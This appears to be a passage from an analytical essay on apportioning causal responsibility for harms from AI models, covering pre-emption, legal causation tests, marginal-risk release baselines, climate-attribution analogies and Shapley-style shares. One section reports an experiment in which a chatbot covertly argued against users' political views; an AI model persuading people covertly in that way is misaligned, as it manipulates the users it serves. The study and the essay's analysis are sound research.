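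This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the outcome before another can. If the bullet and the shell had struck together, each with enough force to kill, neither would have pre-empted the other. Both situations are forms of overdetermination, which means that more contributions are present than the harm needs. Removing only one of them would not have saved the soldier that day.

Gatto and Campbell show that the order in which the components arrive can determine whether one model pre-empts the other. Suppose a fraud crew has messages from both model A and model B and needs only a bank account. Opening the account completes both mechanisms at once, so neither model pre-empts the other. If the crew already has the account and model A finishes its messages first, A pre-empts B. Suzuki therefore distinguishes the share of cases that an exposure sped up from the share that it caused. In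 the first case, A did not speed anything up, but it was still one of the causes.

Epidemiologists can estimate excess cases but usually can't identify etiologic ones. With AI, it may be possible to identify etiologic cases but not to estimate excess ones. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, notes that the cause of a single case can rarely be identified, and gives as an exception a bullet that investigators can match to a gun. A developer's usage records can provide similar evidence. OpenAI could see that the scam crew in Cambodia was using ChatGPT, which is good evidence that ChatGPT played a causal part. But usage records don't show what the crew would have done without it.

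### A model that comes out seven months early

Suppose a certain kind of attack requires a model as good as A, and criminals carry out ten such attacks a month once they have one. Model B, which is equally good, comes out seven months later. In the first T months after A's release there are 10 × T attacks. If A had never come out, there would have been 10 × (T − 7). The difference is 70 attacks, and the extra share is 7 ÷ T.

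| Months since A's release | Attacks | Attacks if only B had come out | Extra attacks | Extra share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 100% |
| 14 | 140 | 70 | 70 | 50% |
| 28 | 280 | 210 | 70 | 25% |
| 70 | 700 | 630 | 70 | 10% |

The share falls, but the number of extra attacks stays at 70. An assessor who reports only the percentage can make A look almost harmless by choosing a long enough period. If the criminals keep using A after B comes out, A is one of the causes of all 700 attacks.

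If a harm can happen only once, the excess attributed to A can disappear when the assessor counts over a longer period. Suppose thieves would steal the designs for a particular weapon in month 3 with A, or in month 10 with B if A were unavailable. An assessor who stops counting after six months finds one theft that would not have happened without A. After a year, the excess is zero. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives a similar example with two pairs of twins, in which one twin in each pair is exposed. In one pair, both twins die before the study ends, but the exposed twin dies sooner. In the other pair, both survive the study. The risk of death during the study is the same with and without the exposure, even though the exposure brought one death forward.

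Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the lost time directly when time matters. Tay-Sachs disease and Huntington's disease each cause nearly all early deaths among people who have the disease, but Tay-Sachs kills in early childhood and Huntington's usually in adulthood. This difference would show up in years of life lost but not in the etiologic fraction.

When an AI model makes a harm happen sooner, the value of the lost time depends on what defenders would have done with it. Suppose 1,000 organisations have the same security flaw, and each month a tenth of those still vulnerable fix it. After seven months, 478 are still vulnerable. A seven-month delay would have protected the other 522, so the harm to them would not have happened anyway. If nobody fixed the flaw, the delay would only postpone the attacks.

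The calculation also assumes that B's release date doesn't depend on A's. If A's release prompts a competitor to release B sooner, then without A, B would have arrived more than seven months after A's release date, and A's release adds more than 70 attacks.

### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On this index, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. The benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

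If we treat this lead as the wait for an equal substitute, the extra share of attacks over 14 months would be 50%, but the interval allows anything from 21% to 93%. Epoch AI measured the lead against a trend line, though, rather than against a model that criminals could use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, so an equal rival might have been less than seven months away. Progress may also have been speeding up. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

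Because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, most criminals could not use it. For them, the relevant delay is the time until the release of an equally capable model that they can access and that will help them.

The estimate also covers only part of an attack. An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and Epoch AI thought it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Organisations found many more after they got the model, but they were also spending far more on looking. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got reports of one low-severity flaw and four false alarms from the model. But Wiblin points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that people were most worried about the discovery of serious unknown flaws in key software, which no good benchmark measured.

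### Tests for overdetermined harm

The leave-one-out effect has a legal counterpart in the "but-for" test, under which someone's conduct is a cause of an injury only if the injury would not have occurred without it. If two people light separate fires and either fire alone would have burnt down the house, neither person's conduct is a cause under this test.

One remedy is to remove the candidates together, as a German legal formula does. It counts each of several conditions as a cause if removing any one of them changes nothing but removing them all prevents the outcome. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that this counts too many things as causes. If model A wrote every scam message and B was merely available, removing both would have stopped the fraud, so the formula makes B a cause. It would also make an irrelevant object, such as the crew's coffee machine, a cause if someone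 listed it with A and B. The joint effect of removing several models likewise can't show which of them had a part in a particular fraud.

Wright and Puppe instead defend the NESS test, which Wright named in 1985, building on earlier work by Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it was needed to complete a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. With two fires, each fire completes a sufficient set with the fuel and the oxygen, so both are causes. The test also works when no single contributor is sufficient or necessary. If three people vote for a proposal that needs two votes, each vote completes a sufficient set with one of the others, so all three are causes.

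In pre-emption cases, the word "actual" limits causes to parts of a mechanism that was completed. Wright and Puppe describe a victim who drinks a lethal poison but is beheaded before it takes effect. The poison would certainly have killed the victim, but it was not a cause because the process of death by poisoning never finished. Likewise, an idle model B would have written the crew's messages if model A had not, but it wrote none, so it was not part of any completed mechanism and is not a cause. Model A, the crew and the payment channel are all causes. If each model wrote enough messages for the whole fraud, both are causes. The test can't identify which mechanism ran, so an assessor has to establish that separately.

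The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more formal definition of actual causation. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* explains it with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so the bottle's breaking did not depend on her throw in the ordinary sense. But it did depend on her throw under the contingency that Billy doesn't throw. Further conditions in the definition rule out Billy's throw as a cause, provided the model of events records whose rock hit the bottle. If the model records only who threw, both throws count as causes.

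*Quantifying Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, uses a later version that lets an assessor hold other facts fixed, but only as they actually were. If B was idle, the assessor can hold fixed that B wrote no messages. Taking away A then leaves no messages and no fraud, so A is a cause. Taking away B changes nothing, whichever facts the assessor holds fixed, so B is not a cause. If each model wrote enough messages for the fraud, neither is a cause alone under this version, but the two together are.

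Chockler and Halpern go on to measure how much responsibility a cause has. They define its degree of responsibility as

1 ÷ (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a degree of 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five others must switch before one vote matters, so each has a degree of 1/6.

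In the fraud, the crew and the channel each have a degree of 1. If both models wrote enough messages, the fraud depends on each model only once the other is removed, so each has a degree of 1/2. If B is idle, it has a degree of 0, and A's degree depends on which contingencies we allow. If we allow one where the crew loses A and still leaves B unused, A has a degree of 1. If that is too unrealistic, we have to remove B first, and A has a degree of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity for Suzy. Here, 1/2 seems better for A, since criminals who lost one tool would surely pick up the other.

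| Test | Both models wrote enough messages | Only A wrote messages, B was available |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 for each | 0 for each |
| Shapley value | 8.3 for each | 8.3 for each |
| NESS | Both are causes | Only A is a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl, later version | The pair is a cause | Only A is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 for each | A: 1 or 1/2; B: 0 |

The first two rows are the same in both columns because we calculated those measures using only the harm with each set of tools available, regardless of which tool the crew used.

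Degrees of responsibility add up to 3 in the fraud with two active models, so they are not shares. Like Shapley values, they also have the awkward feature of depending on how many substitutes were available. If we assume that the crew would have used any of nine other available models, A's degree falls to 1/10, though A did the same work.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that someone should expect, given their beliefs before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A developer might think that criminals will use its model in a fraud, with a 60% chance that they will have no other model and a 40% chance that they will also use an equally good one. Its degree of blame would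 then be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2, or 0.8. As with Friedenberg and Halpern's measure, a court could instead use the beliefs that the developer ought to have had.

### How courts handle multiple causes

Courts disagree about what to do when the but-for test fails. According to Wright and Puppe, a few keep the test and deny that anyone caused the injury. Many accept a cause that was either necessary for the injury or sufficient to produce it without the competing cause. Others ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" or a "material contribution", which Wright and Puppe consider labels for a conclusion that the court has not explained.

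They also separate causation from liability. Under what they call the "no worse off" limitation, a person who caused an injury may escape liability if it would almost certainly have happened anyway from a cause nobody is responsible for. So a careless person might not have to pay if their fire reached the house before a lightning fire did. The developer of A would find it harder to use this defence if the harm would otherwise have come through another careless developer's model.

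Asbestos cases also raise a problem of proof. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, can develop decades after a worker breathed in fibres at several workplaces, and doctors can't tell which employer's fibres caused it. In Fairchild (2002), Britain's House of Lords let such workers claim from any employer that had negligently exposed them. In 2006 it ruled that each employer owed only a share of the damages, but Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, so a worker can again recover the full amount from one employer. In *Drywall Mud and Muddy Doctrine*, Gold complains that courts have long disguised policy choices as findings about causation, especially when the stakes are high and the causes complicated.

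A worker's lung cancer may also have needed both smoking and asbestos. Greenland and Robins propose a way to keep the payments from exceeding the loss in such cases. Suppose that among ten sick workers with both exposures, asbestos alone caused two cases, smoking alone caused three, four needed both, and one had another cause. Nobody can tell what caused each worker's cancer. The asbestos company would pay each worker 20% of the loss, plus whatever part of the shared 40% the court assigns to it. The company would pay 40% in total if the court split the shared part equally, and 60% if the court assigned it all to the company. Greenland and Robins stress that the split is a legal question, not a scientific one. They noted in 1988 that the party responsible for the asbestos usually paid everything.

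Market-share liability deals with interchangeable products. Many companies sold the drug DES to pregnant women, and some of the women's daughters later developed cancer but could not show whose pills their mothers had taken. In Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly (1989), New York's highest court made the companies pay in proportion to their share of the market. Wright and Puppe report that the court did not exempt a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy even if it proved that its pills could not have harmed a particular plaintiff, because the exemption would have upset the proportions.

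A similar rule could apply to scam messages that investigators can't trace to a particular model. If criminals used model A for 60% of these scams and model B for 40%, their developers would pay 60% and 40% of the damages. Neither developer could avoid liability by arguing that the criminals would otherwise have used the other model. These shares would be hard to measure because a developer can count requests to a hosted model, but not what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

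### Attributable fractions as evidence in court

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant more probably than not caused the injury. Some American courts have used epidemiology to estimate the probability of causation. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes Cook v. United States, a 1982 case about a nerve disorder after swine flu vaccination. The court reasoned that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, it was more likely than not to have caused a given instance of the disorder. The probability is the (RR − 1) ÷ RR term in Miettinen's formula, which equals 50% when the relative risk (RR) is 2.

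But this fraction counts excess cases, and a plaintiff may be an etiologic case without being an excess one. In the leukaemia example the relative risk is 24 ÷ 18, or 1.33, so the formula gives 25%. A court that applied it would reject all 24 claims, even if the radiation had made every soldier ill five years early.

The formula can also be too low for a second reason. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) leaves timing aside and calculates the range of probabilities that fit a given pair of risks. The lower limit is 1 − 1 ÷ RR, the same as the formula. The upper limit is the chance of staying well without the exposure divided by the chance of falling ill with it, or 100% if that is smaller. Suppose 10 people in 100 fall ill without the exposure and 15 in 100 with it. The exposure might have added 5 cases and prevented none, in which case it caused a third of the 15. Or it might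 have prevented all 10 original cases and caused 15 new ones, in which case it caused all 15. The probability that it caused a given case could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 100%. The upper extreme is implausible for radiation, but an AI model could well help some criminals and mislead others.

*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) therefore warns against concluding from a relative risk below 2 that causation is improbable. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking and lung cancer, agrees. It accepts a relative risk above 2 as enough for the plaintiff if nothing else about the case suggests otherwise.

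Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes the objection about timing, arguing that epidemiologists can calculate relative risks for separate periods after the first exposure. That helps in some cases, but it would not help in Greenland and Robins's example, where an exposure halves everyone's remaining life and the death rate is constant over time both with and without the exposure. The death rate with the exposure is then twice the normal rate in every period, so the formula always gives 50%, even though the exposure shortened every life.

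### Should causal responsibility affect a release decision?

Suppose the developer of A knows that criminals will use the model but would do the same harm with B. A would be a cause of the harm but would add nothing to it. The argument for releasing A is that a decision can change only what happens next. Withholding A would keep the developer out of the fraud, but the victims would still lose their money to criminals using B, and honest users would lose a good tool. Parfit's advice to compare the differences that choices make leads to the same conclusion.

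The main counterargument is that, in practice, the people who predict that a harm would have happened anyway usually want to release the model, so their forecast may be biased. The forecast can also be self-fulfilling if each developer releases because it expects the others to. It is also a familiar excuse, and few people would accept it from someone who sold a gun to a known murderer on the grounds that the shop next door would have sold him one.

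Someone who cares only about consequences can accept much of this, because an estimate of what the release changes should include the chance that B never appears, the months that defenders could use and the effect on competitors. Williams and colleagues add that stricter safeguards can bring a company customers, staff and influence over future rules. If a release would change nothing even after counting all these effects, causal responsibility seems a poor reason to withhold the model, but a better reason to make the developer watch for misuse and help pay for the damage.

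However, a duty to pay also affects whether developers release their models. Suppose criminals commit $100 million of fraud, half with model A and half with model B, and a court makes each developer pay for its half. If each developer earns $20 million from its model, both will withdraw their models and the fraud will stop. But if B is an open-weight model whose developer is outside the court's jurisdiction, only A's developer will withdraw its model. The criminals will then use B for all of their fraud, the victims will lose the same $100 million, and A's honest users will lose access to it.

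## Small contributions that add up

Many models each add a little to a harm, and the total damage depends on how their contributions combine. If the contributions simply add up, each does the same damage however many others there are. If there is a threshold, contributions do nothing until there are enough of them, and then they do a lot of damage. When developers compare each new model with a baseline that already includes its predecessors, every model can pass the test while the total risk keeps rising.

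### Steady addition and thresholds

Suppose ten scam tools each take $10,000 a day, and no two of them target the same victims. Each tool's leave-one-out effect and Shapley value are both $10,000 a day, and these separate effects add up to the joint effect of $100,000. An assessor who considers the tools one at a time can still dismiss each contribution as too small to matter, and so overlook the whole $100,000.

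Now suppose that a bank's fraud team can check 500 suspicious payments a day, and each tool produces 100. The team can handle five tools. With six or more, it falls so far behind that thieves take 100 units of money, and otherwise they take nothing. If all ten tools are running:

- each tool's leave-one-out effect is 0, because the other nine still overwhelm the team;
- each tool's Shapley value is 10, because the sixth tool to arrive adds all 100 units and each tool has a one-in-ten chance of arriving sixth;
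- the joint effect of the ten tools is 100.

Withdrawing any four tools would also change nothing, but withdrawing any five would prevent the whole loss. A regulator who persuaded four developers to withdraw their tools might therefore conclude that the policy had failed, when a fifth withdrawal would have made it succeed.

In a similar example from Williams and colleagues, a worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma. Each company can truthfully argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. So can any three companies together, since the worker would still have been exposed at the other two. Some courts would hold every company liable anyway. Williams and colleagues think an AI company could be especially vulnerable to liability if it had recognised a risk, guarded against it and then relaxed its safeguards because of a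 competitor, since it could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

A tool's effect is zero only if the other tools are certain to be running. A developer who has to decide without knowing whether they will be should consider the chance that exactly five of the other nine will run, because the tenth tool changes the outcome only in that case. If each of the nine has a 50% chance of running, that probability is 126 ÷ 512, or about 25%, so the developer's tool adds about 25 units in expectation, more than its Shapley value of 10. If each has a 90% chance of running, the probability falls below 1%.

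### Releases against a moving baseline

Suppose the risk of some catastrophe is 1%, and a rule lets developers release any model that adds no more than two percentage points to the existing risk. Developers then release ten models in turn, each slightly more capable than the last and each adding one point. All ten pass, and together they raise the risk to 11%. The rule would have blocked a single model that added those ten points.

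This can happen even if every measurement is right. Write S₀ for the world before the first release, S₁ for the world after it, and so on. The ten marginal risks add up exactly to the whole increase:

[v(S₁) − v(S₀)] + [v(S₂) − v(S₁)] + … + [v(S₁₀) − v(S₉)] = v(S₁₀) − v(S₀).

The fault is in the rule, which covers only one bracket at a time. A running total would reveal the danger here, but not in the bank example, where the leave-one-out effects are all zero.

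The rule also gives companies a reason to release models in small steps. A company whose new model would add five points could instead release five versions that add one point each. The blogger who compared AI developers to careless virus laboratories makes this objection, and points out that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, they raise it by 10% together.

Williams and colleagues call the gradual version of this problem a "boiling frog" effect. Each company may reasonably judge its own contribution to be small, and the public may not react because no single step is dramatic. They contrast this with a race to the bottom, in which one company drops its safeguards and others quickly follow. They also note that Meta considers a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold, so it might accept weaker safeguards on a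 useful model. Other companies, comparing themselves with Meta, might then relax their own.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make total risk grow exponentially. Whether it does depends on how the limit on added risk is set. If each release may add two points, the risk grows in proportion to the number of releases, so it grows exponentially only if the number of releases does. A limit set as a percentage of the current risk is more dangerous. If each release may add 10% to the current risk, ten releases can multiply it by 2.6 and fifty can multiply it by 117.

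The paper says comparisons with other models can be valuable when used alongside other comparisons. But it argues that models with poor safeguards are already widespread, so a developer who is allowed to use any of them as a baseline can justify almost anything.

Imprecise measurement makes the problem worse, because trials too small to detect a one-point increase may show no increase ten times in a row. As one safeguard, the paper suggests comparing the upper end of the confidence interval with the limit. If the estimated increase for a release is one point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, the model passes a two-point limit on the central estimate but fails on the upper end. The developer would then need a larger study before claiming that the model was within the limit.

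### One, two or three developers

The blogger also argued that one developer's marginal risk can't be very small, because only three to ten developers are at the frontier. On a naive calculation, each adds between a tenth and a third of the total risk. Dividing an unacceptable risk of human extinction by three or ten would not make it acceptable.

A reader replied with a counterexample. Suppose that each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making that AI safe. Whichever developer gets there first decides the outcome, because a safe AI would stop dangerous ones from emerging later. With n developers, the chance of disaster is

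0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

| Developers | Chance of disaster | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds about 3% of the total risk, far less than a third. The blogger accepted the correction and replied that the naive calculation is more accurate when the risks are smaller. For example, if each developer has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 1.99% with two developers and 2.97% with three, so the third developer adds almost exactly a third of the total.

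In the reader's example, the right figure depends on the decision being made. If two developers are certain to continue, the third would reduce the risk by 2.88 percentage points by stopping. If nobody else is building such an AI, a developer that starts adds 72 points. If all three agreed to stop, they would prevent the full 89.28 points. If only two agreed, they would prevent 17.28, because the remaining developer would still pose a risk of 72%. Because the developers are alike, the Shapley value gives each an equal share of 29.76 points. The three could use these shares to divide the cost of a joint safety programme.

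2.88 points is small only compared with the other figures. With a world population of 8 billion, it represents about 230 million expected deaths. The reader was also not defending the third developer, and agreed that a calculation like this ignores the possibility of coordination.

The blogger noted that developers use similar technology, so their AIs may all turn out safe or all dangerous, which reduces the risk an extra developer adds. But the blogger also noted that an extra developer intensifies competition. If the third developer made everyone hurry, so that the chance of a safe AI fell from 10% to 5%, the total risk would be 94.24%, and the third developer would have added 7.84 percentage points.

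### Repeated doses of persuasion

Experiments can sometimes test whether small effects accumulate. For example, some people fear that chatbots could gradually change people's politics by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

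Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they usually assign people to openly persuasive conversations, which a chatbot can't force on its users.

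The result is good evidence that two months of covert persuasion would not transform people's opinions, but weaker evidence about whether small effects add up. The chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, so it may have made very few attempts to persuade some users. The attempts may also have been weak, or their effects may have faded.

When the effect of each contribution fades, the total effect can have an upper limit. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Suppose that 40% of any effect survives each month, and that someone has one conversation a month, each with an initial effect of 1. The total is 1.4 after the second conversation and 1.56 after the third, and it never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. With a conversation every week and the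 same rate of fading, the limit is about 4.9.

Some effects may not fade like this. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgement that lasted at least two weeks and grew stronger. If an effect persists, the effects of repeated conversations could build up for much longer, although the views of people who already agree with the chatbot can't shift much further.

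Small effects can also accumulate across people. If a tenth of an electorate of 100 million used the covert chatbot, and it moved them all by the same one point on a question put to a vote, about 100,000 people would change sides. Because an election has a threshold, that would rarely change the result, but it could decide a very close one.

### How climate scientists trace damage to single emitters

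Climate scientists have worked on this problem for decades, because no country or company emits enough greenhouse gas to cause most of global warming alone. During the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol, Brazil proposed that developed countries cut their emissions in proportion to their historical responsibility for warming. The proposal required calculating how much of the warming each of those countries was responsible for.

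The calculation would be easy if warming were exactly proportional to emissions. But each additional tonne of carbon dioxide has slightly less effect than the one before, because the gas already in the air absorbs much of the relevant radiation. Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, compared seven ways to handle this and preferred two. Enting, in *Automatic differentiation in the analysis of strategies for mitigation of global change*, explains how they work:

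- In the time-slice method, scientists run a climate model with emissions stopping at successive dates. They attribute to each period the extra warming that its emissions produce.
- In the marginal method, they calculate how much the warming would change if one emitter's emissions changed very slightly. They then scale the results so that they add up to the total warming.

An invented example with a much stronger curve shows how the methods can differ. Suppose warming equals the square root of total emissions. Country X emits 9 units and country Y later emits 16, so total emissions are 25 and the warming is 5.

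| Method | Country X | Country Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Time-slice | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Marginal, scaled to the total | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Without X, the warming would be the square root of 16, or 4, so X's leave-one-out effect is 1. The time-slice method attributes 3 to X because X emitted first, when each unit of emissions caused more warming. It attributes less to Y, the later emitter, even though Y emitted nearly twice as much. Comparing each new AI model with the models already released uses the same arithmetic.

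In the realistic examples that Trudinger and Enting studied, the results from different methods typically differed by no more than a few percent. The choice of method caused about a fifth as much variation as other choices, such as which climate model to use. The gaps in the fraud example are far larger because A and B are perfect substitutes, which makes the example much more nonlinear than the earth's atmosphere.

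Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, extend the calculation to money. They count emissions from a company's own operations and from customers who burn its fuel, so this too is a harm with many actors. For each company, they:

1. Remove its carbon dioxide and methane from the historical record and run a simple climate model about a thousand times with different settings.
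2. Convert the difference in global temperature into a difference in the five hottest days of the year in each region.
3. Use the observed relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to estimate the lost income.

Chevron's emissions caused an estimated 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020. Through extreme heat, they cost the world economy an estimated $1.98 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% interval from $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. The estimated loss from all 111 companies in the study is $28 trillion, about half from investor-owned companies and half from state-owned ones. Losses rise almost linearly, by about $834 billion for each percentage point of global emissions since 1850 that a company produced. Because the losses are nearly additive, removing companies one at a time and summing the results gives nearly the same total as removing them all together.

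The estimates still depend on a choice of dates. A company responsible for 5% of emissions caused $4.2 trillion in losses if the count starts in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around when scientists reached a consensus on climate change. Callahan and Mankin leave that choice to courts and policymakers.

A contribution to a long series of events can also be much easier to establish than a contribution to any one of them. The interval for losses attributed to Chevron is well above zero for the whole period, but for the Russian heatwave of 2010 alone it runs from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. By analogy, investigators might be able to show that a model increased fraud over a year, but not that it made any particular fraud worse.

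But the analogy with AI fails in several places. The most serious is that the Chevron estimate doesn't account for substitutes, and a dispute about an AI model's contribution can be entirely about whether a substitute was available. Callahan and Mankin hold everything outside the climate constant, including the global oil trade. If Chevron had never existed, other companies would probably have sold some of the same oil. The $1.98 trillion therefore measures the damage from Chevron's emissions, which could be much more than the damage the world would have avoided without Chevron.

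Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. AI use has no comparable unit. A million chatbot messages may do no harm, while a single answer may supply the last step someone needs to build a weapon. Researchers can estimate a company's past emissions from public production figures, but nobody has comparable records of how open-weight models are used. Criminals and defenders also change their behaviour in response to a new model, a complication with no equivalent in the physics of the atmosphere. Methods for attributing climate damage to individual emitters are therefore a better guide to high-volume harms such as spam than to a rare attack that needs several steps.

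### Effects too small to notice

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that a contribution can be harmful even if it is too small for anyone to notice. In his example, each of a thousand torturers used to torture a separate victim by turning a switch a thousand times. No single turn made a difference that the victim could feel, but together the turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer just as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

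If unnoticeable effects didn't count, the new routine would make all the torturers innocent, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody on its own. On this view, people should consider the harm they and others do together, as well as the difference their own act makes.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan has argued that such cases don't need a special principle about sets of acts, because the expected harm of a single act is enough to make it wrong. If a thousand turns take someone from mild pain to severe pain, some of the turns must make a difference that the victim would report. Suppose ten do. A torturer who doesn't know which ones they are, and who makes one turn for each of a thousand victims, has a 1% chance of making each victim's pain noticeably worse and should expect to do so for ten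 of them.

Kagan's reply works well for a developer whose model slightly raises a risk, since risk assessors should count expected harm. It works less well when the contributors know they are far past a threshold. If all ten scam tools are certain to be running, the expected effect of withdrawing one is zero, because it would save nobody any money. Parfit could still say that the tool's developer acts wrongly as one of a group that overwhelms the bank, but he would then have to say who belongs to the group, which is no easier than choosing the players for a Shapley value.

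### Fixed baselines, caps and shared budgets

The simplest remedy for a moving baseline is to tie it to a fixed date, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done for some thresholds. This works for the ten successive releases, because the third model is three points above the starting risk and exceeds the two-point limit, but not for ten models that are separate sources of risk, such as models from ten developers that each have about a 1% chance of causing a serious accident.

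| What the assessor compares | Ten models, each more capable than the last | Ten separate sources of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each release with the world just before it | All ten pass | All ten pass |
| Each model alone with the fixed baseline | The third fails | All ten pass |
| Everything released so far with the fixed baseline | The third fails | The third fails |

The comparison in the last row amounts to a cap on total risk. It accounts for both kinds of accumulation, but it requires estimating the combined risk from every developer's models. Using marginal risk was supposed to make that kind of estimate unnecessary.

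Wide safety margins make the cap less dependent on an exact estimate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* proposes acting when the increase in risk is "substantial", before it becomes severe. For open-weight models, it suggests a limit about halfway to the ability of a human expert. It also recommends setting some limits without counting a model's safeguards, because users can often bypass or remove them. Such margins would also block some safe models.

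A cap also puts the whole burden on the last developer. If two careless developers use up the allowance, a more careful third developer can't release anything that adds risk. If the first two models are open-weight, nobody can withdraw them to make room. The remaining option is to lower the risk in other ways, such as improving the bank's checks. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Somebody also has to track the total. Williams and colleagues think a gradual increase is especially plausible if no regulator or other body does.

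A shared risk budget would divide the allowed risk among developers in advance. If ten developers shared two points a year equally, each could add 0.2 points a year. A developer would gain nothing by releasing a model in smaller steps, because every step would count against the same 0.2 points.

Brazil's proposal would have shared a burden in a similar way, but its history is not encouraging. Negotiators left it out of the draft text of the Kyoto Protocol because it seemed too complicated. Enting found errors in the original calculation that exaggerated Britain's share of responsibility by a factor of about three, yet years later people still occasionally repeated the wrong figure as fact. Estimates of AI risk are much less certain than estimates of warming, and developers would have a strong interest in disputing them.

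The regulator would also need a rule for how much of the budget each release uses. If each model adds a steady amount of risk, it uses that amount. In the example with three developers, counting only each one's leave-one-out effect would record just 8.64 points of a total risk of 89.28. In the bank example, counting by order of release would mean that the first five tools use none of the budget and the sixth uses all of it. For a threshold like the bank's, it makes more sense to limit whatever pushes the total past the threshold, which here is the number of suspicious payments. If each of the ten tools could produce only 40 a day, the team would have at most 400 to check, which is below its capacity. Criminals would ignore such a quota, but payment companies could enforce one by limiting how many transfers new accounts can make.

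Not every developer would join an agreement to hold back models. If each model adds the same amount of risk, a partial agreement still helps, because each developer that holds back a model prevents one point of risk whatever the others do. If the harm depends on reaching a threshold, as in the bank example, the same agreement can be useless when it is one developer short.
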